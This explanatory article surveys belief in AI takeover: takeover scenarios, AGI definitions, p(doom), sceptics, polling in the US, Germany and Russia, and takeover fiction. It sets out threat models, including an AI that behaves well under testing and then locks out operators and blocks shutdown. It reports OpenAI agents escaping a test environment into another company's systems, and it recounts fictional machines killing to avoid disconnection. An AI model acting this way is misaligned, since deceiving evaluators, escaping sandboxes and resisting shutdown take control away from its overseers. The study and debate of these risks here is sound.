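# The belief that machines will come to dominate humanity, and its sceptics in the technology industry

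## What machine domination would mean, and who argues about it

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, rather than humans, decide humanity's future. The English novelist Samuel Butler predicted something similar in 1863. For most of the time since, the idea appeared mainly in fiction and in the work of futurists, who make long-range claims about technology and society. Business leaders and legislators now discuss it too. Some people who build AI say publicly that their field could lead to a takeover, while others in the industry call the idea science fiction, bad science or a sales pitch.

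### What counts as a takeover

The definition depends on who makes the decisions, so several things that people fear from AI, including job loss, fall outside it. If software takes over the work of half a country's accountants, the accountants suffer, but voters, owners and ministers still decide what happens next, and they can tax or ban the software. Job loss matters here mainly as a possible cause of domination. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such route, in which AI becomes capable enough for wide use and pushes people out of paid work, and people who cannot earn lose first their autonomy and finally the means to buy what they need to live.

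Harm that people do with AI is also separate from machine domination. *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025) reports a warning from Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped found the methods behind current AI, that a terrorist could use an AI tool trained in virology to create a pandemic. In that case a person chooses the target and uses AI to attack it. Similarly, if a ruling clique used AI to watch and police everyone else, the tyrants would still be human. Bengio's example comes close to machine takeover only when he adds that an AI system could, in theory, devise such a biological weapon on its own.

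Either extinction or takeover can also happen without the other. The terrorist's pandemic could kill everyone without a machine ever having held power, and people might live on under a takeover, even comfortably. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a world in which labour's share of national income falls towards zero while people get by on dividends, state benefits or a basic income. AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, until nearly all activity serves ends unrelated to people. Living standards need not fall at any point. In a harsher variant, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people go short even though the economy looks rich by standard measures.

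Researchers define existential risk as the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. By that definition, a machine takeover that left people comfortable would also be an existential catastrophe if nobody could reverse it.

### Three ways control could pass

The best-known form of machine domination is a sudden seizure of power. In one hypothetical case, a new AI system behaves well while its makers test it. Once it runs on enough computers, it locks out its operators, takes control of communications and bank accounts, and blocks every attempt to switch it off, all within days. Arguments for this scenario usually rest on instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and to gain resources and power. Many also include an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI improves AI at an accelerating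 pace.

Humans could lose influence slowly without a plot or a single dominant machine. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed near 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. A government funded by taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on its citizens' work would have much less reason to care what they think. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that did not, and the winners would spend some of their money on shaping law and opinion. This argument is based on incentives, and no one has yet observed the full sequence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique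 of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence.

People might also hand control to machines on purpose. A deadlocked parliament could give an AI system the final say over the budget and the army, believing that it judges better than ministers do, and could write the law so that no later parliament can take the power back. Some futurists would count this as progress. The line between deliberate handover and slow loss of control is blurred. A firm that lets software choose its suppliers does so deliberately, but nobody in the firm has decided that humanity should give up control.

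An objection that defeats one of these scenarios may not apply to another. If someone proved that AI systems will never seek power, the sudden seizure would lose most of its plausibility, but the slow loss would not, because Kulveit and colleagues describe it as happening without any coordinated power-seeking by machines.

### The machines in question

Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), systems that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a system has to pick up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world to do this well. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Nowadays it is usually an LLM with tools attached. It might search the web, write a program, run it and correct the errors.

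GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the clearest example of what such systems could do by late 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) collects its scores. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of an ordinary computer. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, the independent ARC Prize foundation measured 62.7% with its standard software around the model and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between steps. The foundation cautions that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman singles out computer use as the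 main advance, because a model that works from the screen, keyboard and mouse can operate programs that were not adapted for it. He also concedes that OpenAI's agents had earlier found "very creative" ways out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Ben Goertzel, a veteran of the field who has used Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

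Whether a system like this amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on the definition. AGI ordinarily means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, while superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Kahn (2026) notes in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that public discussion often conflates the two. Musser also distinguishes the breadth of a system's abilities from their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first LLMs were general but barely articulate.

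Definitions of AGI leave much room for disagreement. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman defined it as an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and asked Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, when that would be possible. "I think it's now," Huang replied, and he declared AGI achieved. He added that the company would not have to keep its value, and later in the interview he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building another Nvidia at zero.

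A few weeks later, Forecasting Research's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked about something far more demanding. It counts a system as AGI only if people can buy it, it costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, and it beats a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A strong professional is better than nine in ten workers in the occupation, and the system has to beat them on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. An expert who held exactly those two views would give only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050.

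So Huang can say that AGI is here while a panel of experts puts it a quarter of a century away, and they could both be right about what machines can do. (Huang repeated his claim in September, this time about Astra and without defining AGI.) Other definitions fall in between. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a team that included Bengio, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with tests that psychologists developed for people. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the summer of 2025, scored 57%, with excellent results in some areas and very poor ones in others, such as long-term memory.

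Most of these yardsticks are weak guides to the risk of takeover because they measure what a system knows and can work out, and much less what it can do by itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the well-educated-adult test leaves out autonomous action. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the definition used by the forecasting site Metaculus too strict, because it includes robotics, where progress lags, and also too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to pursue a long task. A machine that passed every examination would be unlikely to take over if it could not follow a plan for a month, while one that failed half of them might still be dangerous if it was good at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Bengio told Stone that there may never be a moment when AI becomes AGI, because machine abilities grow so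 unevenly.

### What a p(doom) is

Participants in the dispute often summarise their view as a p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. A p(doom) of 10% expresses how strongly one person believes this will happen, although the notation makes it look like a measurement. It means roughly that the person would consider nine to one against fair odds for a bet on the catastrophe, if there were a way to collect the winnings. An insurer can base a one in a thousand chance of a house fire on counts of houses and fires, but nobody can count the civilisations that built superintelligence and see how many suffered a catastrophe.

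Personal probabilities still have some value. If a weather forecaster says "10%" on two hundred days and it rains on about twenty of them, her judgement deserves trust. A takeover will happen at most once, so no forecaster can build a comparable record for it, and the best substitute is a forecaster's record on other questions. Averaging many people's estimates does not change this, because the average is also a judgement that cannot be checked against such a record.

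Two people may also mean different things by p(doom). The term can refer to extinction or to any permanent loss of control, and it can cover the next ten years or all of the future. Some people quote the risk on the condition that superintelligence arrives. Someone who sees a 50% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, can truthfully report a p(doom) of 20% or 10%.

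### Who disagrees, and about what

Many members of the public think that machines could one day take control, though few have studied the arguments. Some futurists expect this as the next step in evolution and speak of the singularity, a point past which humans can no longer predict or control machine-driven change. A circle of philosophers and AI researchers has developed the argument that a superintelligent machine would seize power, partly with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Some developers also warn about their own work. On the day in September that Huang announced that AGI had arrived, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns, as The Next Web reported in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

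Some scientists and engineers, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, disagree with them, arguing that a machine has no urge to preserve itself or to rule unless somebody builds one in. Some executives and investors reject the warnings for other reasons, and a number of them suspect the companies issuing the warnings of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Other critics think that talk of AGI and takeover draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

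The opponents grouped here as sceptics deny three different things. Some deny that takeover is likely. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang told Stone that he finds the argument wholly implausible, and that people who make it are ascribing to machines the growth-at-all-costs values of Silicon Valley founders. Others deny that the necessary machines are near. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, said in an October 2025 lecture that society was betting about a trillion dollars that AGI is close and that LLMs are deeply flawed imitators, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Astra has not changed his mind. He answered Huang's September claim by pointing to ten difficult tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had set, of which a system should manage at least eight. Still others deny that takeover deserves the attention it gets. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University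 of Washington, worries more about privacy, the environmental harm done by data centres and chatbots that encourage people to kill themselves.

A person can hold any one of these views without the others. In an interview with TechRadar, *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’*, the investor Marc Andreessen maintains that AGI arrived in the first half of 2026, but he dismisses the fear that it will replace human jobs. Even if Marcus is right about LLMs, some other kind of machine could still seize power decades later. Evidence against one view also need not count against another. A model that solves research-level mathematics is a problem for someone who thinks capable machines are far off, but not for Chiang, whose point concerns what such a machine would be inclined to do. If there were a modest but real chance of takeover, Bender could still reply that the other harms are certain and have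 victims now.

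## What the public believes and what the polls measure

In the autumn of 2026 most Americans told pollsters that they worried about AI endangering humanity, though the share depended heavily on the question. Polls of much the same public, taken within little more than a month, produced figures of 73%, 63%, 33% and 17%. Together, they suggest that about a third of American adults consider the danger serious and another quarter to a third consider it possible without much conviction. Very few seem to treat it as a leading political issue.

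### How one public produces several headlines

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for the news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September, just after several AI developers had publicly warned that their technology might kill everyone. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

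Politico added these groups together and wrote that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", a sentence that reappears in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The Common Dreams headline goes further, because a person can judge a risk to be moderate without fearing it. Using the same answers to the same question, a more cautious editor could have left out the moderate answers and reported 37%, or counted only the near-certain ones and reported 17%.

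Two weeks later, on 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults in a national poll were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. People can be concerned about an outcome they do not expect. A mother who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred may be very concerned because of what she would lose, while someone who puts it at one in five may have decided not to worry. The phrase "could potentially" is also easy to agree with, since almost nobody can rule out what an unknown future system might do. Respondents who did not share the concern had to describe themselves as "not so concerned" or "not concerned at all" about a threat to their own species, and 25% did so.

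Ipsos obtained a much lower figure when it surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post between 9 and 13 October. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. Ipsos used a panel recruited by random sampling, which is generally more reliable than a panel of volunteers.

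The polls agree much more closely on the stronger answers. Quinnipiac found 38% very concerned, Politico's top two answers come to 37%, and Ipsos found 33% who saw a high risk. The questions are worded too differently for a precise comparison, and some of the agreement may be luck, but "about a third" is a safer summary than either headline figure. People without a settled opinion can easily pick a mild answer such as "somewhat" or "moderate", so a headline figure that includes those answers counts many undecided people as believers.

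Even the stronger answers need some caution. Many of the 17% who told Public First that destruction was almost certain were probably expressing alarm or distrust, with no particular probability in mind. Taken literally, their answer was far more pessimistic than the estimate of Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist whose warning was part of September's news. He put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, although the Public First question set no deadline.

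Two polls from April 2023 show the effect of wording more clearly, because they were only eleven days apart. On 3 April YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. On 14 April Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults how likely such an extinction was, and weighted the answers to represent the population. It estimated that 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. Many of the people who say they are concerned evidently do not expect extinction in their lifetime.

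Asking about likelihood does not solve the problem if the question has no time limit. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 adults YouGov surveyed for Yahoo News in October 2025 thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Android Central adds that 60% of the same sample thought it likely that AI would become advanced enough to help solve problems like cancer and climate change. Since the two shares add up to 113%, at least 13% of respondents must have called both outcomes likely. A simpler reading than that they expected both is that people often say "somewhat likely" when they mean little more than that they can imagine something happening, though a person could consistently expect AI to help cure cancer and later destroy humanity.

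Conditions in a question also affect what its answers mean. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, half of Americans thought it very likely that such AI would do significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects those safeguards to be in place could agree without being very worried.

Opinion on what to do also depends on the options a poll offers. Politico gave respondents a choice between pausing development because AI is already good enough and continuing it for the sake of the benefits, and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four positions, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults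 conducted from 16 to 18 September, found very few who wanted to stop AI altogether. A moderate option attracts people who would otherwise have to choose a side, so Politico's 48% probably includes many who would have been content with a slowdown.

### Fear of the machine and fear of its owner

Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. In the CBS survey, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

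This makes the 73% less reliable as a count of people who believe in an AI takeover, since many of those counted mainly fear what other humans will do with AI. But the 33% excludes people who fear autonomous machines and worry even more about human misuse, because Quinnipiac's question made respondents choose the larger worry.

Few pollsters ask about control directly. The Yahoo News survey did, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. That is ten points more than the share who expected it to destroy humanity, so some people apparently expect a loss of control without destruction. In an October Ipsos poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. This sounds close to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit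 and colleagues describe, but respondents may have been thinking of something more ordinary, such as a student who can no longer write an essay unaided.

### Whether the fear has grown

Asking the same question repeatedly is the best way to measure a change in opinion. YouGov put its question about the end of the human race to 1,989 adults on 20 November 2023 and found 43% concerned, slightly fewer than in April. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 adults, carried out around the start of December 2024, in which 36% were very or somewhat concerned about the same possibility. Concern fell while the technology steadily improved, which suggests that fear does not simply track what machines can do.

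Concern had risen again by 2026, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023, when the series began, to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives it barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

The series does not show what caused the split. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, which may have led conservatives who trust him to discount them. Liberals may also dislike the technology partly because they dislike the executives who appear beside him. Both explanations fit the pattern, but others would too.

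The developers' warnings of September 2026 probably explain little of the high poll figures that followed, because opinion had barely moved. Reuters and Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults in the four days to 20 September, and 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, which could be chance given the three-point margin of error. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In its March release, Quinnipiac had already noted that Americans were using AI more and liking it less.

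These repeated questions concern society and daily life. Fear for human survival may have jumped while answers to them stayed level, but a pollster would have had to ask the same survival question just before and just after the warnings to show that. The evidence indicates that the souring of public opinion was well under way by the spring.

One apparent surge in fear of AI is largely an effect of the questionnaire. Chapman University in California ranks Americans' fears every year, and in 2026 two fears about AI entered its top ten for the first time. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) presents this as AI climbing the chart. But Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek account of the results, reports that the 2026 survey was the first to ask specifically about AI, so these fears could not have appeared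 in earlier rankings.

### Who is worried

In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain, and that nearly equal shares called the risk moderate. Almost all of the difference came from the answer between those two, "significant", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

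Ipsos found a larger party gap a month later, when 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. CBS News, however, reported that views did not closely follow age or party, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Clearer Thinking tested sixteen concerns about AI and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall worry. Personal characteristics together explained only 8% of the differences between people in that study, and only being a woman and being spiritual had effects large enough to mention.

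The evidence on whether familiarity reduces fear is contradictory. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the survey of late 2024, people who claimed to know a great deal about AI were also more worried than average, at 49%. Chapman, by contrast, found that 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of those who never used it.

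Part of the explanation may be that Chapman's comparison concerns politics and the other two concern extinction. The kind of person who uses AI may also have changed. When the tools were new, many frequent users probably followed the subject and knew the arguments about superintelligence, but by 2026 weekly users included a large part of the ordinary workforce. Having worked in technology seems to make little difference. In a separate YouGov survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults.

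People's claims to know about AI are a poor guide to their actual knowledge. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, fewer than half of adults correctly judged whether AI can deceive humans, and even fewer correctly judged whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

### Germany and Russia

etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026) reported in November on a survey of 1,006 Germans aged 16 and over by Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry. In the survey, 49% feared that an AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity. A larger share, 80%, saw AI in the wrong hands as a danger to humanity, so Germans, like Americans, worry more about the people who use AI than about AI acting on its own. An emergency off switch on every AI system had the support of 92%.

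Among the same Germans, 56% regarded AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for humanity, whereas 57% of Americans in the Ipsos poll called it bad for society. The questions are not identical, but the answers suggest that fear of extinction does not depend on a general dislike of AI. A person may think that AI will probably do good and still take seriously a small chance that it will cause human extinction.

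In Russia, the polling group Russian Field and the magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online between 3 and 6 November 2026 whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% called the fears definitely justified, 41% rather justified, and 31% exaggerated. Offering both views in the question is good practice, because people tend to agree with a statement presented alone. However, respondents can call a fear "rather justified" without expecting it to come true.

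Older people are more worried about AI than younger people in both Germany and Russia. In Germany, 61% of people aged 65 and over feared extinction by AI, compared with 34% of those aged 16 to 29. In Russia, 68% of people over 60 thought the fears justified, compared with 49% of adults under 30. In the United States, the young appear to be more pessimistic. Ipsos found that 65% of Americans under 30 thought AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, and the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found more concern about the pace of AI among the young, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports. But neither American question mentions extinction or loss of control, so young Americans may mainly be afraid for their jobs, and older Americans might be the more fearful group if asked the same question as the Germans.

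### How much the belief matters to those who hold it

Extinction ranks low when people compare it with other dangers of AI. In the Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. Extinction came last of the five risks listed, at 33%. In YouGov's general survey of technology, too, fewer people worried that a technology would end the human race (41%) than worried about misinformation (84%) or personal privacy (83%).

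AI also ranks well below older fears as a likely cause of extinction. When YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 67% said so of a world war and 62% of an act of God. The figure for AI was 44%, just above that for a worldwide inability to have children. When Rethink Priorities asked in April 2023 which threat was most likely to end humanity, about 4% named AI and 42% named nuclear war.

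Rankings by likelihood do not measure how much people care. Someone who gives extinction a one in ten chance could reasonably decline to call the risk high and still consider it the most important problem in the world. A better test is whether the issue competes with others for a person's vote, and by that test the belief looks shallow. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About a quarter thought extinction by AI likely, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues, so most of those who thought extinction likely must have ranked at least two other issues above AI.

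That poll predates the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents and the September warnings, so the 6% may since have risen. In a discussion the magazine published, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make the issue matter to voters. His colleague Lakshya recalled that polls had given little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the American abortion ruling, would hurt Republicans until it happened.

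Chapman's survey, which NORC conducted with 1,221 adults between 7 and 21 April, supports the view that people think first of nearer harms. Its top ten fears included two about AI, harm to the political process (51.9%) and harm to the economy (49.7%). Corrupt government officials came first at 61.1%, as they do year after year, and a new world war came second at 58%.

People's behaviour gives another reason to doubt the depth of the belief, though a weaker one than it first appears. SmarterArticles notes that in the same Yahoo News survey in which 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The article observes that readers hear that a safety researcher expects the worst, and within the hour they ask a chatbot to draft an email. But one person's refusal to use a chatbot would do nothing measurable to prevent an AI takeover,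 and worry about nuclear war does not show in what people buy either. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press of AI's course, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main worry was losing his job to self-driving lorries.

Support for government action is broad by comparison. About eight in ten adults in the Associated Press poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 86% in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Respondents give up nothing by supporting such measures in a poll, and people who worry only about fraud or jobs have reason to support them too. Three quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but about half of Politico's believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction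 are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

### What happens when people hear the argument

Most respondents in a national poll have never heard a full case for or against a takeover. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied an audience that had just heard one. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes.

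Attendees filled in the same anonymous survey before and after. The main question was how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Each person chose one of seven bands, from under 5% to above 95%. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which the study summarises as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the change look larger than it was, because with bands this wide, a few people near the middle can move the median a whole band by changing their answers. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

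People newer to the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had previously heard a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, with an average shift of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised their estimate and 3% lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it, but the group is too small to show much. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to engage with the counterarguments. The experts may also have heard the arguments before and had nothing new to react to.

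The audience was not representative of the general public, since its members had chosen to attend a talk about a book on human extinction from AI. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate of the risk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey, although the audience's question assumed unimpeded development and the researchers' did not. At that point, 93% of the audience also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The same statement had the support of 70% of voters in a national poll in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

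The shift itself also calls for caution. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to give higher numbers after listening to the speaker, even anonymously. The speaker and the moderator also ran the study, and they did not check weeks later whether the new estimates had lasted. The result still helps in interpreting the national polls, because it shows how little it can take to change the estimate of someone new to the subject. An hour with an equally persuasive sceptic might have moved the same newcomers' estimates in the opposite direction, but the study did not test this.

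## The stories behind the expectation

Far more people have seen an AI takeover in a film than have heard a full argument for expecting one. The plot of those films is about a century old. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. By 1923 the play had been translated into thirty languages.

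### Čapek's robots and their descendants

The robots in the play are artificial people of flesh and blood, assembled in an island factory and sold as cheap labour. One of the factory's scientists, Dr Gall, makes a few of them more sensitive and gives one, Radius, a better brain. Radius stops working. When Helena, the general manager's wife, suggests that he could take charge of other robots, he replies, "I want to be master over people." Robots abroad have meanwhile seized firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. In their manifesto, they call man a parasite, claim that robots are stronger and more intelligent, and order all robots to kill mankind and then return to work. They spare one builder, because he works with his hands as they do.

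In Čapek's play, robots do so much of the work that people have become superfluous, and births have ceased well before the revolt. Universities petition for limits on production, but the company's shareholders refuse, governments want more robot soldiers, and manufacturers keep ordering. Gall says nobody has the courage to demand a halt because robots are so convenient. Even after the revolt starts, the managers plan to open a factory in every country, making "National Robots" of different colours and languages who would hate each other too much to unite against humans. Čapek had thus already combined a sudden seizure of power with something like the gradual loss of economic worth that Kulveit and colleagues describe, with commercial and military competition driving both.

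The best-known films kept the revolt but gave the shareholders a smaller role. *Blade Runner* (1982), the closest to Čapek, has manufactured workers who escape slavery in space and return to confront their maker. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills astronauts after learning that they may disconnect it. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a military system called Skynet starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. Unlike Radius, who wants power for its own sake, HAL and Skynet fight to survive, which is close to the motive that instrumental convergence predicts. Many people therefore know that argument's conclusion from films long before they hear its premises.

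Several writers think revolt seems the natural ending to stories about intelligent machines because these stories are really about slavery. In a speech reported in *You've all read the Murderbot series, I presume?* (2024), the novelist Martha Wells quoted her colleague Ann Leckie, who calls the takeover plot a slave-revolt story that casts the slaves as super-powered villains. According to The Conversation's *AI slaves*, the master-slave relation dominates current accounts of AI. Kanta Dihal, a Cambridge researcher who studies stories about AI, argues in *Enslaved Minds* that giving machines mental faculties raises ethical questions that giving them muscle power does not, and that intelligent machines might be as justified in rebelling as human slaves were. Some versions of the story take the machines' side. In *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?*, Mudede (2024) describes "Clear", a 1983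 track by the Detroit duo Cybotron that celebrates the machines' victory.

An essay for the World Economic Forum (2018) explains why advertising can feed the same fear. People think servitude is incompatible with having a mind, so a company that promises a thinking machine to do their drudgery also makes them think of rebellion. Dihal makes the related point in a lecture that the humanlike qualities a machine would need to fulfil people's hopes would also let it choose not to.

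The comparison with human slaves explains why rebellion is easy to imagine, but it is weak evidence that a machine would rebel. Slaves had needs and attachments that slavery violated, while an engineer could build a very capable system without any. Storytellers have also imagined intelligent machines that serve without rebelling. In Homer's *Iliad*, where the Royal Society begins its history of imaginative thinking about intelligent machines, the god Hephaestus has golden servants with minds of their own who help him walk. There are few films about obedient machines, perhaps partly because obedience gives a plot little conflict.

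### Four hopes and four fears

Machine revolt is only one of the standard stories about AI. Dihal and her colleague Stephen Cave surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. Whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on who has control.

People hope that AI will give them much longer lives (immortality), but they fear losing their identity (inhumanity). They hope for a life free of work (ease) and fear that nobody will need them (obsolescence). A machine that meets every desire (gratification) could leave people with no use for each other (alienation). A nation may hope that AI will give it power over others (dominance) and fear that the AI will turn against it (uprising). In this scheme, the takeover story comes from an ambition to dominate other people, which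 fits *R.U.R.*, where governments order robots for their armies.

*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed the British public about all eight ideas some years before ChatGPT. The sample was 1,078 members of an online panel, with answers weighted to represent the population. Respondents who had heard of AI, 85% of the total, first described it in their own words. They then read a definition and eight one-sentence scenarios in random order. For each scenario, they reported whether they had met it in the media or in conversation, and rated on ten-point scales how they felt about it and how likely it was. In the table, the three highest ratings count as "likely" or "excited" and the three lowest as "concerned".

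| Story | Scenario, shortened | Had heard it | Likely | Concerned | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Medicine might let us live forever | 19% | 19% | 21% | 25% |
| Inhumanity | We might become more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 38% | 8% |
| Ease | Computers might do more tasks for us | 53% | 48% | 13% | 29% |
| Obsolescence | Machines might replace humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 51% | 8% |
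| Gratification | AI might become the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 30% | 11% |
| Alienation | We might prefer AI to human company | 20% | 18% | 51% | 8% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons might strengthen our military | 30% | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Uprising | Computers might become more powerful than us | 44% | 30% | 45% | 7% |

Cave and colleagues write that most respondents thought an uprising likely, but their figures do not support this. Only 30% gave it one of the top three ratings and 16% one of the bottom three, so more than half were in between. About a fifth expected it to affect them personally in their lifetime. The scenario was also much milder than its label. It did not mention a revolt, and someone who believed only that computers would become more capable than people could have agreed with it.

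The answers give some support to the idea that each hope contains a corresponding fear. Two of the four supposed hopes, gratification and dominance, caused more concern than excitement. Cave and colleagues infer that respondents recognised the same scenario whether it was described in hopeful or frightening words. That is a reasonable reading of the answers about the perfect friend, since the sentence describing it contained nothing unpleasant. The answers about smarter weapons are less convincing evidence, because many people would never have called such weapons a hope.

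### Prophecy without God

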